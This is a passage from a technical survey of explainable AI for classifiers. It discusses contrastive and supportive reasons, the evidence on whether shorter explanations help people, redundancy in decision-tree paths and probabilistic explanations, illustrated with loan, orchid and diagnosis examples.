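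A counterfactual explanation can also include unnecessary changes. Dana would have got the loan if she had owed $15,000 and had a guarantor, but debt and guarantor together are not a contrastive reason, because either change alone would have been enough. Liu and Lorini prove that, for yes-or-no features, every contrastive reason gives a true counterfactual. A true counterfactual is guaranteed to give a contrastive reason only when it changes a single feature.

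Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, criticise contrastive reasons for guaranteeing that some change would alter the prediction without specifying which change. Their example is a classifier that chooses where to take a friend. It picks the beach on hot days, the mountain on mild days if she likes climbing or on freezing days if she likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. If the day is freezing and she likes reading, it picks the cinema. Temperature is a contrastive reason for this choice because changing it to hot would switch the choice to the beach, but changing it to mild would still give the cinema.

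Such reasons can be useful to people even when features have more than two values. If the bank named Dana's debt without giving a figure, she would still learn that she could get the loan without changing her income or her job. The paper's conclusion that such reasons are useless in this case is therefore too strong.

Amgoud and Cooper also show that this vagueness is hard to avoid. They set out nine axioms, which are properties that an explanation method might have, and prove that some combinations are impossible. In particular, no method can do all of the following:

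- give an explanation for every case
- build it only from facts about that case
- guarantee that any change to those facts would alter the prediction

For example, the classifier would still pick the cinema for the friend who likes reading if the day were mild, if she liked climbing, or if the day were mild and she liked skiing. So no fact or pair of facts about her case gives the required guarantee.

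Methods that supply new values can always find an explanation, because some combination of values leads to another class. According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing counterfactual methods supply new values, and those values need only work for the case at hand. Amgoud and Cooper call such values "sufficient reasons", meaning sufficient for a different outcome, but Darwiche and Ji use the same term for supportive reasons.

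### Any other class, or a named one

When a classifier has only two classes, any change in the prediction gives the other class. With three or more, the foil can be any other class or a named one. Ignatiev and colleagues call the first kind of explanation basic and the second targeted. The definition of a targeted reason replaces κ(x) ≠ c with κ(x) = d, where d is the named class.

A contrastive reason that targets a named class is never shorter than the shortest basic reason. Any change that switches the prediction to the named class also changes the original prediction, so every targeted reason contains a basic reason.

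Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give the example of a classifier whose three classes are types of a disease, numbered 0, 1 and 2. It picks the most probable type given a patient's blood pressure, heart rate and CT scan. For a patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan, it predicts type 2.

| Question | Changes that would be enough |
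|---|---|
| Why type 2 rather than any other type? | Normal blood pressure |
| | Negative scan and low heart rate |
| Why type 2 rather than type 0? | Negative scan and low heart rate |
| | Low or normal blood pressure and low heart rate |
| | Normal blood pressure and negative scan |

One change is enough to get a different diagnosis, but getting type 0 takes two. Normal blood pressure alone would lead to type 1.

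Zhang and Darwiche's explanations also include the values that would leave the prediction unchanged, which answers much of Amgoud and Cooper's objection. "Blood pressure" is a contrastive reason here, but only a normal reading would change the diagnosis, since the classifier would still predict type 2 if blood pressure were low.

The duality that Ignatiev and colleagues proved covers only basic reasons. But Zhang and Darwiche answer the question about type 0 by merging types 1 and 2 into a single class, "not type 0", and finding what would take the patient out of it. With only two classes, the duality applies again, but the supportive reasons now explain why the patient does not have type 0 rather than why the patient has type 2.

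### Explaining both outcomes together

A contrastive reason identifies what would have to change for the other outcome, but not why that outcome would follow. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) develops a fuller kind of explanation, partly inspired by Lipton's Difference Condition.

A contrastive explanation of why two cases had different outcomes has three parts: a statement about the first case, a matching statement about the second, and a context that they share. Each statement, combined with the context, must guarantee its case's outcome. The whole explanation must be as short as possible. If several are equally short, the one with the longest shared context is chosen.

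Dana could use this method to compare herself with the neighbour who has the same finances and a guarantor. The explanation would be that she has no guarantor and her neighbour does, while both earn at least $30,000, have held their jobs for at least a year and owe more than $20,000. This explanation involves four features, only one of which is in the contrastive reason. From the other three, Dana can learn that having a guarantor was enough for her neighbour only because he also passed the income and employment tests.

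Geibinger and colleagues prove that, even in propositional logic, deciding whether such an explanation of a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

The shortest reasons why a single case did not have another outcome can differ from the smallest change that would produce that outcome. In an example from Geibinger and colleagues, a bird counts as a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It counts as a seagull if it has no pouch, is less than a metre in size, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird being classified is large and white, with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing.

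This bird already has a white body and webbed feet, so the smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove its pouch and make it smaller. But the shortest sufficient description of a seagull is a small bird with no pouch and a grey wing. That description uses three features, while the one that fits this bird's colouring uses four. An explanation built from the shortest reasons therefore mentions a grey wing, even though this bird could become a seagull without one. That explanation is better for learning to recognise seagulls, while the smallest change is better for judging how close this bird came to being one.

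## Brevity: what is counted, and when shorter is better

The length of a reason can mean at least four things: the number of tests, distinct features, words or new concepts it contains. Counting features makes it possible to prove things about length, but a reason with few features can still be tiring to read when written out in sentences.

Suppose a lender refuses Maya a loan, and either of these explanations would be enough to account for it:

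- "You earn more than $20,000 but less than $50,000, and also less than $35,000."
- "You have a thin file and no guarantor."

The first comes from a decision path that tests Maya's income three times. The second uses a lenders' term for a short credit history, which she would probably have to look up.

| Unit | Income explanation | Thin-file explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 3 | 2 |
| Distinct features | 1 | 2 |
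| Words | 14 | 8 |
| New concepts | 0 | 1 |

Each explanation is shorter on two of the four counts. The number of words also depends on the writer's phrasing. "You earn between $20,000 and $35,000" gives the same information as the first explanation in six words. An experiment that varies one of these counts therefore gives only weak evidence about the others.

### The argument from working memory

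The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. An explanation with too many parts will overload readers if they have to keep every part in mind at the same time. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, take this to suggest some limit on the size of explanations, but add that an item can be a whole chunk of information. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

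Limited working memory is a reason to keep explanations short, but it is hard to derive a maximum number of features from it because people group features differently. A loan officer might treat "high debt and no guarantor" as one familiar item, while an applicant treats it as two. The argument is also weaker for written explanations, because readers can look back at the page.

Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of length make an explanation harder to use. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. Participants read made-up rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that they could not rely on their own knowledge. They used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing one fact would change the answer.

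Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each new concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in more lines made no significant difference. People were less accurate at answering "what if" questions about the effect of a changed fact than at predicting a recommendation.

People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a recurring combination of conditions under a name than when the rules spelled it out each time, even though the CIA example suggests that naming should help. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. People probably also took longer because they had to learn these names on the spot, whereas they already know what the CIA is.

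None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so people may have taken longer on the harder rules. The experiment is good evidence that longer explanations slow people down, but not that they cause mistakes.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) provides some evidence that people make more mistakes with larger models. Business students with no experience of any of these formats classified cases, checked statements about a classifier and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018), larger models led to less accurate, slower and less confident answers, although the link was weaker in parts of the study.

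Format mattered too. The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and their outcomes in a grid. They also voted tables the easiest to use. A table can take up more space than a tree with the same logic, so the most compact format is not necessarily the easiest.

The length of the relevant path through a tree seems to matter more than the size of the whole tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) put 98 questions to 69 people about trees with up to 11 leaves. The depth of the deepest leaf that someone needed to answer a question mattered most. This supports giving people short paths, but it doesn't show that they would do better with only part of a path.

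### Why people may prefer longer explanations

Lage and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Tania Lombrozo for the finding that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. People would therefore not necessarily prefer the shortest explanation, because it might be so short that it seems unlikely to be the real reason.

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a case from 1993 in which doctors rejected rules from a decision tree as too short. The doctors preferred explanations that gave a weight to every feature, sorted into evidence for and against. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, students found larger models more comprehensible when the subject was labour contracts, but preferred smaller models when it was contact lenses. The researchers expected the students to know more about labour contracts than about contact lenses.

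A short rule can also identify something without describing it well. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that a trunk is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but someone who knew only that would not know that elephants are large and grey and have tusks.

They ran their own test with 158 pairs of rules, each with a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. One short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The longer rule in that pair required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. In all, 258 people gave 1,002 judgments of which rule was more plausible.

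People tended to favour longer rules about mushrooms and the quality of life in cities. Kendall's tau correlation between length and plausibility was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, where 0 means no relationship. It was close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects.

Part of this preference may come from misreading "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests need not be both. A reader who takes a rule's "and" this way will think that each extra condition lets in more cases, when it excludes some. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with new participants who had to answer questions that checked for this mistake. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened to 0.28 for mushrooms. That leaves good evidence of the preference only for mushrooms, where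 people might sensibly want more than one sign before calling something edible.

Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, compared two versions of "even if" explanations for loan decisions. The shorter version told a customer, for example, that the bank would have approved even a $65,000 loan. The longer one added that this was because of the customer's fair credit score. Participants chose the longer version as more useful 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% for refused ones. The study had only 15 participants and did not test whether the extra clause helped people with any task.

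### Leaving out steps and adding reasons

The length of an explanation depends partly on how many steps it includes and whether it gives reasons for them. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) studied both in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*. They showed 100 people a robot's route across each of three maps, with seven levels of explanation, from none to a detailed account.

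One version listed every move. A selective version listed only the moves at "critical" squares, where the choice of direction made a real difference to the route, with a note that the other decisions did not matter. More participants preferred the full list (57.7%) than the selective one (26.3%). Participants also rated their understanding and trust lower with the selective version, though they spent less time on it.

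More people preferred explanations that included a reason, even though the reason made them longer. When the text described a single move, 46% preferred the version that also said the move led to the shortest route, while 38% preferred the description alone. The gap was larger, 48% to 32%, when the reason was about keeping future routes flexible.

The team also combined the two changes in what they called a contrastive explanation, which gave reasons for the critical moves only. In their example, the full list has seven moves and 49 words, while the combined explanation has four moves and 75 words. Despite its extra words, people spent much less time on the combined explanation than on the full list. The contrastive text was also longer in a preference study with decision trees. In the paper's summary, the team credits contrastive explanations with increasing understanding, but in their analysis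 they found no such increase for the combined version.

These results are evidence against selection more than against brevity in general. The selective text was only ten words shorter than the full list in the printed example, and it introduced a new concept, the critical square. Participants only rated their own understanding, so the study cannot show whether they actually understood the route less well.

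### Contrast at equal length

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) varied the length of explanations separately from whether they were contrastive. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program's policy, which specifies what to do in every situation.

Participants first memorised the policy of a maze player called Alice, who moves up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stays put if she is blocked. They then used a decision tree to predict the next move of a different player. A complete tree gave that player's move at every leaf, while a contrastive tree gave it only where it differed from Alice's, and the remaining leaves read "same as Alice".

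Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten. The team analysed data from 51 of the 87 participants and excluded the other 36 for failing practice questions. Each person answered one question for each type of explanation in each of four combinations of sizes.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete easier |
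| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Accuracy did not differ significantly in any row, and the contrastive trees never did significantly better, even with half as many leaves. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people may have struggled to keep Alice's policy in mind. If so, counting leaves understates the length of a contrastive tree, because the reader also has to remember everything that "same as Alice" stands for. The team expects that contrastive trees might do better when the complete trees are too large to follow, but they did not test this.

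This is the clearest evidence here that contrast does not help by itself, but it concerns descriptions of a whole policy. Dana, who was refused a loan because she had a large debt and no guarantor, could understand that a guarantor would have got her the loan without memorising a second tree.

### Contrastive answers from software agents

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies explanations of single actions. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent is a program that pursues goals by choosing among plans, each available under certain conditions. These agents choose actions rather than classify cases, so the results apply to classifiers only by analogy.

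One example is an agent that fetches its staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. Asked why it did so, it can give six facts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of the six reasons remain: it had its own card, and it preferred using that card. Winikoff's method filters out the other four because they would also have been true if the agent had borrowed a card.

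Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of goals and plans, then compared full and contrastive answers for every action and every possible foil. Once full answers had more than ten facts, the median size of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant as the full answers grew, so contrastive answers shortened more complex explanations by more.

The method only removes facts from the full answer, so its contrastive answers cannot be longer than the full ones. Contrastive reasons for a classifier have no such guarantee. The simulation measures how much the filter shortens answers, at least in randomly generated trees.

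Winikoff then tested the explanations on people, keeping 104 of 161 responses after removing those that failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants saw three scenarios with a robot making pancakes and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios.

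People preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios and the full explanation in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. Length does not explain the split, because in all four scenarios with a significant preference, the contrastive explanation gave one fact and the full one gave three to five.

The information omitted from the short version seems to matter more. When the robot mixed ingredients by hand, people liked "I do not have a mixer", which leaves out only that the robot wanted to make pancakes. When it flipped a pancake with a spatula, the foil was tossing the pancake, so the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This left out that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that people did not have tossing in mind as the foil. The drone scenario in which people preferred the full version has a similar problem. The drone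 flew to a charging station, and the contrastive explanation was that it was not there yet, which left out its low battery.

Participants trusted both the robot and the drone more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with between 3 and 3.2 with full explanations. However, two of the three full explanations for the drone wrongly described its task as guiding a rescuer instead of delivering supplies. This mistake may have lowered trust in the drone, but it can't explain the result for the robot.

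Participants rated their understanding significantly higher with contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios. In two, they were more confident that the system had acted correctly. Their ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly. Because the scenarios were tested separately, a single significant difference in understanding is weak evidence.

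Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In the spatula and low-battery scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. These were also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation. Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust and confidence.

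The agents behaved sensibly in every scenario, so trusting them more was reasonable. The study does not show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice when an agent was wrong or predict what it would do next.

### Preference, perceived understanding and performance

Preference, perceived understanding and performance do not always match. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who received useful explanations and people who received empty ones rated them similarly for explanatory power but performed differently. The researchers concluded that the participants lacked the expertise to recognise a good explanation.

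People may also prefer longer explanations than they can use well. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the largest group of participants preferred explanations with fewer than 16 concepts, but accuracy was highest with no more than eight.

This helps explain the mixed evidence on brevity. Objections to short explanations are based mostly on what people choose or find plausible, while support for them is based mostly on how quickly people can use them, so both can be right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found similar inconsistency more widely, between results for trust, usability, understanding and performance.

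### When leaving things out helps

Leaving something out is safest when the reader already knows it. Anyone watching a robot make pancakes knows why it needs pancake mix, and repeating the goal only distracts from the fact that the mixer is missing. Winikoff mentions an earlier study in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. The researchers speculated that telling people what they already knew might be the cause.

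A shorter explanation can also help when there is little time. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone in a self-driving car who has to make a critical decision quickly. Selecting the important steps is a more promising way to save time than adding a contrast, since *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* found contrastive explanations less effective under time pressure.

A shorter explanation does harm when it omits the fact the reader was asking about, as with the drone's low battery. It can also be less precise if the prediction depends on something it leaves out. People who need to understand a whole system may need more than a short reason for one result. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study of a recommendation system in which complete explanations were important for building an accurate picture of how the system worked.

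Lage and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of software that advises doctors, in which overly detailed explanations made doctors trust the software more but also rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but reduced trust. A hospital deciding how much explanation to show its doctors would therefore need to know how often the software makes mistakes and how likely the doctors are to catch them.

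## Why a decision path is often longer than the reason

A decision tree has to sort every possible input, so a path can include tests that matter for other inputs but not for the one at hand. Izza and colleagues take an example from a textbook, a small tree that predicts whether someone will read a message:

1. Is the message short? If not, "skips". If so, go to test 2.
2. Does it start a new thread? If so, "reads". If not, go to test 3.
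3. Does the reader know the author? If so, "reads". If not, "skips".

For a short follow-up from a known author, the tree applies all three tests and predicts "reads". It would also have predicted "reads", at test 2, if the message had started a new thread. The message's length and author are therefore enough to determine the prediction, and test 2 is redundant. The tree still needs test 2 for short messages from unknown authors, because the prediction for those depends on whether they start a new thread.

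Swapping tests 2 and 3 would remove the redundant test from this path but add a redundant test to another. A short message that starts a new thread and comes from an unknown author would then go through all three tests, and the test on its author would be redundant.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Izza and colleagues find redundant tests by freeing the features on a path one after another. A freed feature can take any value, while a fixed feature must meet the path's conditions.

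1. Fix every feature on the path and free all the others.
2. Free one of the fixed features.
3. Walk down the tree from the root. At a test on a fixed feature, follow only the branches that fit the path's conditions. At a test on a free feature, follow every branch.
4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different class, fix the feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other features on the path. Those still fixed at the end form a supportive reason.

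Here is the result for Dana, whom the bank refused because she had a large debt and no guarantor.

| Feature freed | Leaves within reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Refuse | Stays free |
| Time in job | Refuse | Stays free |
| Debt | Refuse, approve | Fixed again |
| Guarantor | Refuse, approve | Fixed again |

Freeing Dana's debt lets the walk reach the test on missed payments. Her path does not test her payment record, so that record is free from the start. The walk therefore follows both branches of the test and reaches an approval.

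The method is fast because each check takes one walk through the tree. It also relies on the tree having no path with contradictory conditions, such as an income both above and below $30,000. Without such paths, every leaf the walk reaches belongs to some possible input.

The reason keeps the tree's own conditions, such as "owes more than $20,000", rather than Dana's exact debt of $26,000, so it applies to everyone who follows her path. However, the method can only find reasons within the path. Luis's path has one test, the income test he failed, so the method can only return his income. To find his other two supportive reasons, a program would have to start with all his features fixed, including those his path does not test.

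### Reading contrastive reasons off the other paths

As with the meningitis tree, a program can find every contrastive reason by taking each path to another class and listing the features whose values in the input violate that path's conditions. It then discards any list that includes all the features of a shorter list.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use a tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids. It tests whether a plant has fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth (spreading sideways by putting out new shoots). A plant with all four features goes through all four tests and is classified as a Cattleya. Seven paths lead to the class for other orchids.

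| Conditions on the path to "not Cattleya" | Where the plant differs | Contrastive reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Not fragrant, more leaves | Fragrance, leaves | Yes |
| Not fragrant, one or two leaves, small flowers | Fragrance, flower size | Yes |
| Not fragrant, one or two leaves, large flowers, not sympodial | Fragrance, growth | No |
| Fragrant, more leaves, small flowers, not sympodial | Leaves, flower size, growth | No |
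| Fragrant, more leaves, large flowers, not sympodial | Leaves, growth | No |
| Fragrant, one or two leaves, small flowers, not sympodial | Flower size, growth | No |
| Fragrant, one or two leaves, large flowers, not sympodial | Growth | Yes |

Four of the lists include growth along with something else, and they drop out because changing growth alone is enough.

The plant has two supportive reasons. One is growth and fragrance, and the other is growth, leaves and flower size. Growth is in both, so the test on it is never redundant. The tests on leaves and flower size are redundant if the explanation gives the first reason, and the test on fragrance is redundant if it gives the second.

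### Redundancy in the smallest possible tree

One might hope to avoid redundant tests by building a smaller tree. Izza and colleagues prove that this can fail completely.

The fraud filter flags any payment with at least one of m warning signs. The tree can test for the signs in any order and flag a payment as soon as it finds one. Until then, it has to keep testing, because the payment might still have one of the remaining signs. A payment that has only the last sign tested goes through m tests, even though that sign alone guarantees the flag, so the path is m times as long as the reason.

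This argument works for any order of tests, so it covers every tree that applies the rule correctly, including the smallest. The gap between path and reason cannot be wider, because a path can mention at most m features and a reason must mention at least one.

The proof shows that such a path must exist, but it does not show that many payments follow it. Suppose there are 20 signs and each appears independently in half of all payments. Half the payments would then leave the tree after one test, and the average would be just under two. If the signs are rare, most flagged payments will have only one. If the signs are also equally common, those payments go through 10.5 tests on average, even though the reason for flagging each one has only one feature.

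Izza and colleagues also work out which trees have no redundant tests. In such a tree, every path is already a supportive reason. The tree must therefore match a set of rules in which no two rules cover the same input, and no rule or condition is unnecessary.

Suppose a clinic invites people under 60 for a check-up if they smoke, and people aged 60 or over if they have high blood pressure. A tree can test age first, then smoking for people under 60 and blood pressure for everyone else. Its four paths have two tests each, and none of the tests is redundant. If the clinic instead invites anyone who smokes or has high blood pressure, both rules cover smokers with high blood pressure. A tree has to test one of these features first, so the path for someone who meets only the other condition includes a redundant test.

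Izza and colleagues argue that few classifiers fit this description, so a tree without redundancy is very unlikely in practice. They do not estimate how few, so evidence for the claim has to come from actual trees.

### How much redundancy real trees have

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI (IAI) and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI). IAI is designed to produce trees that people can understand, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. They ran ITI with pruning to keep its trees shallow.

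On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had at least one redundant feature. Removing the redundancy from an IAI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree.

Paths in the shallow trees could often be shortened only a little. In most of the 30 datasets for which Izza and colleagues list detailed IAI results, paths with redundant features could lose less than 30% of their features on average, which is one or two features in a tree of depth six. In a dataset of loans, 73% of the paths had redundant features, but those paths could lose only a quarter of their features on average.

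Three of the 30 trees had no redundancy. Two of these were very small, but the third, for recognising handwritten digits, had 61 paths. It may have had no redundancy because it has ten classes, so freeing a feature is more likely to change the predicted class.

The reduction in length was much larger in deep trees. In an ITI tree for thyroid disease, one path had 40 tests, while its supportive reasons had five or six features. Some of this difference probably comes from repetition. ITI's trees often test the same feature several times on one path, and listing that feature once shortens the explanation without leaving any feature out.

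Izza and colleagues also examined published trees from programs that search for the best possible small tree.

| Dataset | Program | Paths in tree | Paths with redundancy | Redundant features on those paths, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk1 | BinOCT | 7 | 28% | 66% |
| Monk1 | OSDT | 7 | 57% | 33% |
| Tic-tac-toe | BinOCT | 8 | 75% | 33% |
| Tic-tac-toe | OSDT | 8 | 75% | 43% |
| Compas | OSDT | 5 | 60% | 33% |
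| Monk2 | GOSDT | 9 | 55% | 31% |

One path in OSDT's tic-tac-toe tree tests whether X holds each of five squares. On this path, X holds the top right and bottom right but not the centre, top left or bottom left. The two squares X holds are enough to determine the prediction, so the other three tests are redundant.

These percentages count paths, so they do not show how many people the redundancy affects. Izza and colleagues also report how much the redundant paths cover of the feature space, which is the set of all possible inputs. The average was 20.1% for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. In one IAI tree, 30% of the paths had redundancy but covered only 1% of possible inputs. This measure counts every possible input equally, so it also does not show how many actual patients or applicants would get a shorter explanation.

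In 2020, Ghiasi and colleagues proposed decision trees for diagnosing coronary artery disease, and the longest paths in one of them have 19 tests. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees (Extended Abstract)*, inspected one of these paths, which ends in a diagnosis of the disease, and found that at least 10 of its tests were redundant. There may be more, because they worked by hand after failing to get the tree in a form that software could analyse.

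Izza and colleagues add that an explanation with nine conditions or fewer is far easier to understand than one with 19. They did not test this on doctors, but it fits Lage and colleagues' finding that people take longer to use longer rules.

### Too many supportive reasons to list

Each path to another class gives at most one contrastive reason, so a prediction has at most as many contrastive reasons as the tree has leaves for other classes. Audemard and colleagues prove that a program can list them all in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the number of features. They also prove that a prediction can have exponentially many supportive reasons, even counting only the shortest.

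For example, a decision tree for approving applicants might have 20 stages, each with a main check and a backup check. An applicant who passes the main check moves to the next stage, or is approved if it was the last. An applicant who fails it takes the backup check, and is approved if they pass and refused if they fail.

Suppose an applicant would pass all 40 checks, two at each of 20 stages. They would be refused only if they failed both checks at the same stage, so there are 20 contrastive reasons, each with two features. A supportive reason must rule out refusal at every stage, so it needs one check from each pair. This gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 supportive reasons, each with 20 features.

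Real data can produce even larger numbers. Audemard and colleagues trained trees on 90 datasets without limiting their depth. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 supportive reasons, and the two that they display differ in many pixels. These are the medians for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Supportive reasons per case | Contrastive reasons per case | Size of a supportive reason | Size of a contrastive reason |
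|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 16 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 54 | 14 | 3 |
| Spambase | 15,712 | 50 | 15 | 2 |
| Lending | 459 trillion | 157 | 16 | 3 |

The sizes are numbers of yes-or-no features, which the training program made by splitting numeric features at thresholds. "Income above $30,000" and "income above $40,000" would count as two features, so some of these reasons would be shorter if each original feature counted once.

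Finding a shortest supportive reason is difficult, but in these experiments the fast method of dropping one feature at a time often found one. On the recidivism data, the median size was 14 with the fast method and 13 for the shortest reasons.

Choosing which reason to give is the harder problem. A program that returns one supportive reason out of trillions may give an applicant a largely arbitrary selection of facts. Audemard and colleagues suggest describing all the reasons instead. Their method identifies the necessary features, which belong to every supportive reason, and the relevant ones, which belong to at least one. It also calculates how often each feature appears in them. For the orchid, growth appears in every reason and each of the other three features in half of them.

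Another digit image had about 19 million supportive reasons but only six necessary features and 94 relevant ones. A list of the necessary and relevant features is much shorter than a list of all the reasons, but it does not show which features together are enough for the prediction.

The full lists of contrastive and supportive reasons determine each other, so the contrastive list stores the same information more compactly. This is more useful to a program than to an applicant, who would still have 157 contrastive reasons to read in the median lending case.

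### When equivalent trees give different reasons

Suppose a short message from a known author starts a new thread. The message tree predicts "reads" after testing the length and the thread, so those two features form the reason. If the tree tested the author before the thread, it would still make the same prediction for every message, but the reason for this one would be the length and the author.

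In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, Ji and Darwiche (2023) object that a reason taken from a decision path depends on how someone arranged the tests, not just on what the classifier does. It can also be longer than necessary. In one of their examples, removing the redundant test from a path leaves three features, although two are enough to guarantee the prediction.

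For yes-or-no features, the ordinary definition of a supportive reason avoids this problem because it refers only to the classifier's predictions. So the message has both reasons, whichever tree the program uses. But for features with more values, the ordinary definition gives only the person's own value, not the wider conditions that a path can provide.

As a remedy, Ji and Darwiche propose the general sufficient reason, which can allow several values for a feature. It must be true of the person and guarantee the prediction. Its conditions must be as broad as possible, and no other such reason may use only some of its features.

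In one example, Susan is at least 55, is overweight and has blood type A, and a classifier predicts that she is susceptible to a disease. One ordinary supportive reason is that she is at least 55 and has type A blood. The general version is that she is at least 55 and has type A or B. A second classifier gives Susan the same prediction and the same ordinary reasons, but its general reason lists types A and O. Only the general reasons show that the two classifiers treat blood type differently.

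Ji and Darwiche prove that every ordinary supportive reason comes from at least one general reason, so there are at least as many general reasons to choose from.

The objection is more serious for some uses of an explanation than for others. A bank employee checking how a particular tree handled an application may want a reason that follows its path. Izza and colleagues defend path reasons this way, arguing that a reason from outside the path does little to explain why the tree treats everyone on that path alike. An applicant has no obvious interest in the order of the tests, and two applicants with identical forms should not get different reasons because the bank rearranged its tree.

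### Accepting less than certainty

Even without redundant tests, a supportive reason can be too long to use. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call size arguably the most visible drawback of such reasons. They study a way to shorten them by giving up the guarantee. The precision of a set of features S is the probability that the prediction stays the same when only those features are fixed:

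precision(S) = Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S)

As before, v is the case to explain, c is its predicted class and κ(x) is the class of an input x. A set is δ-relevant if its precision is at least a threshold δ, such as 0.9. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) credits the definition to Wäldchen and colleagues and treats ordinary supportive reasons as the case where δ is 1.

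Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when x₁ is true and at least one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is true. For an input with all four true, a supportive reason needs x₁ and one of the others. If only x₁ is fixed, the other three have eight possible combinations, and the output is "no" only when all three are false. If the combinations are equally likely, x₁ alone has a precision of 7/8. With a precision threshold of 0.85, the explanation can be x₁ alone, which is half as long.

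Fixing more features can lower the precision. Suppose x₂ is false in the input and the rest are true. The precision of x₁ alone is still 7/8, but if we also fix x₂ as false, it drops to 3/4. A guarantee, by contrast, stays valid when we add features.

As a result, a program that drops one feature at a time may stop before the set is as small as it could be, because dropping any single feature would bring the precision below the threshold even though dropping two together would not. Izza and colleagues show that, for decision trees, a program can still find in polynomial time a set from which no single feature can be dropped. In their experiments, these sets usually contained no smaller δ-relevant set.

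High precision can be misleading if the classifier nearly always makes the same prediction. If we reduce applicants to five yes-or-no answers, the loan tree refuses 28 of the 32 possible applicants, or 87.5%. It also refuses 87.5% of those who owe more than $20,000 (14 of 16), so "You owe more than $20,000" is no more precise than an explanation that gives no reason. "You have no guarantor" has a higher precision, about 94% (15 of 16). A lender that uses this method should compare the precision of a reason with the overall refusal rate.

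### Which inputs count as likely

All these figures assume that every combination of answers is equally common, which is not true of real applicants. Suppose that, among people without a guarantor, 90% earn enough, 90% have held their job for long enough, 90% have missed no payments and 70% owe $20,000 or less. If these facts are independent, the tree approves 51% of them, and the precision of "you have no guarantor" falls from 94% to 49%, even though the tree and Dana's form are unchanged.

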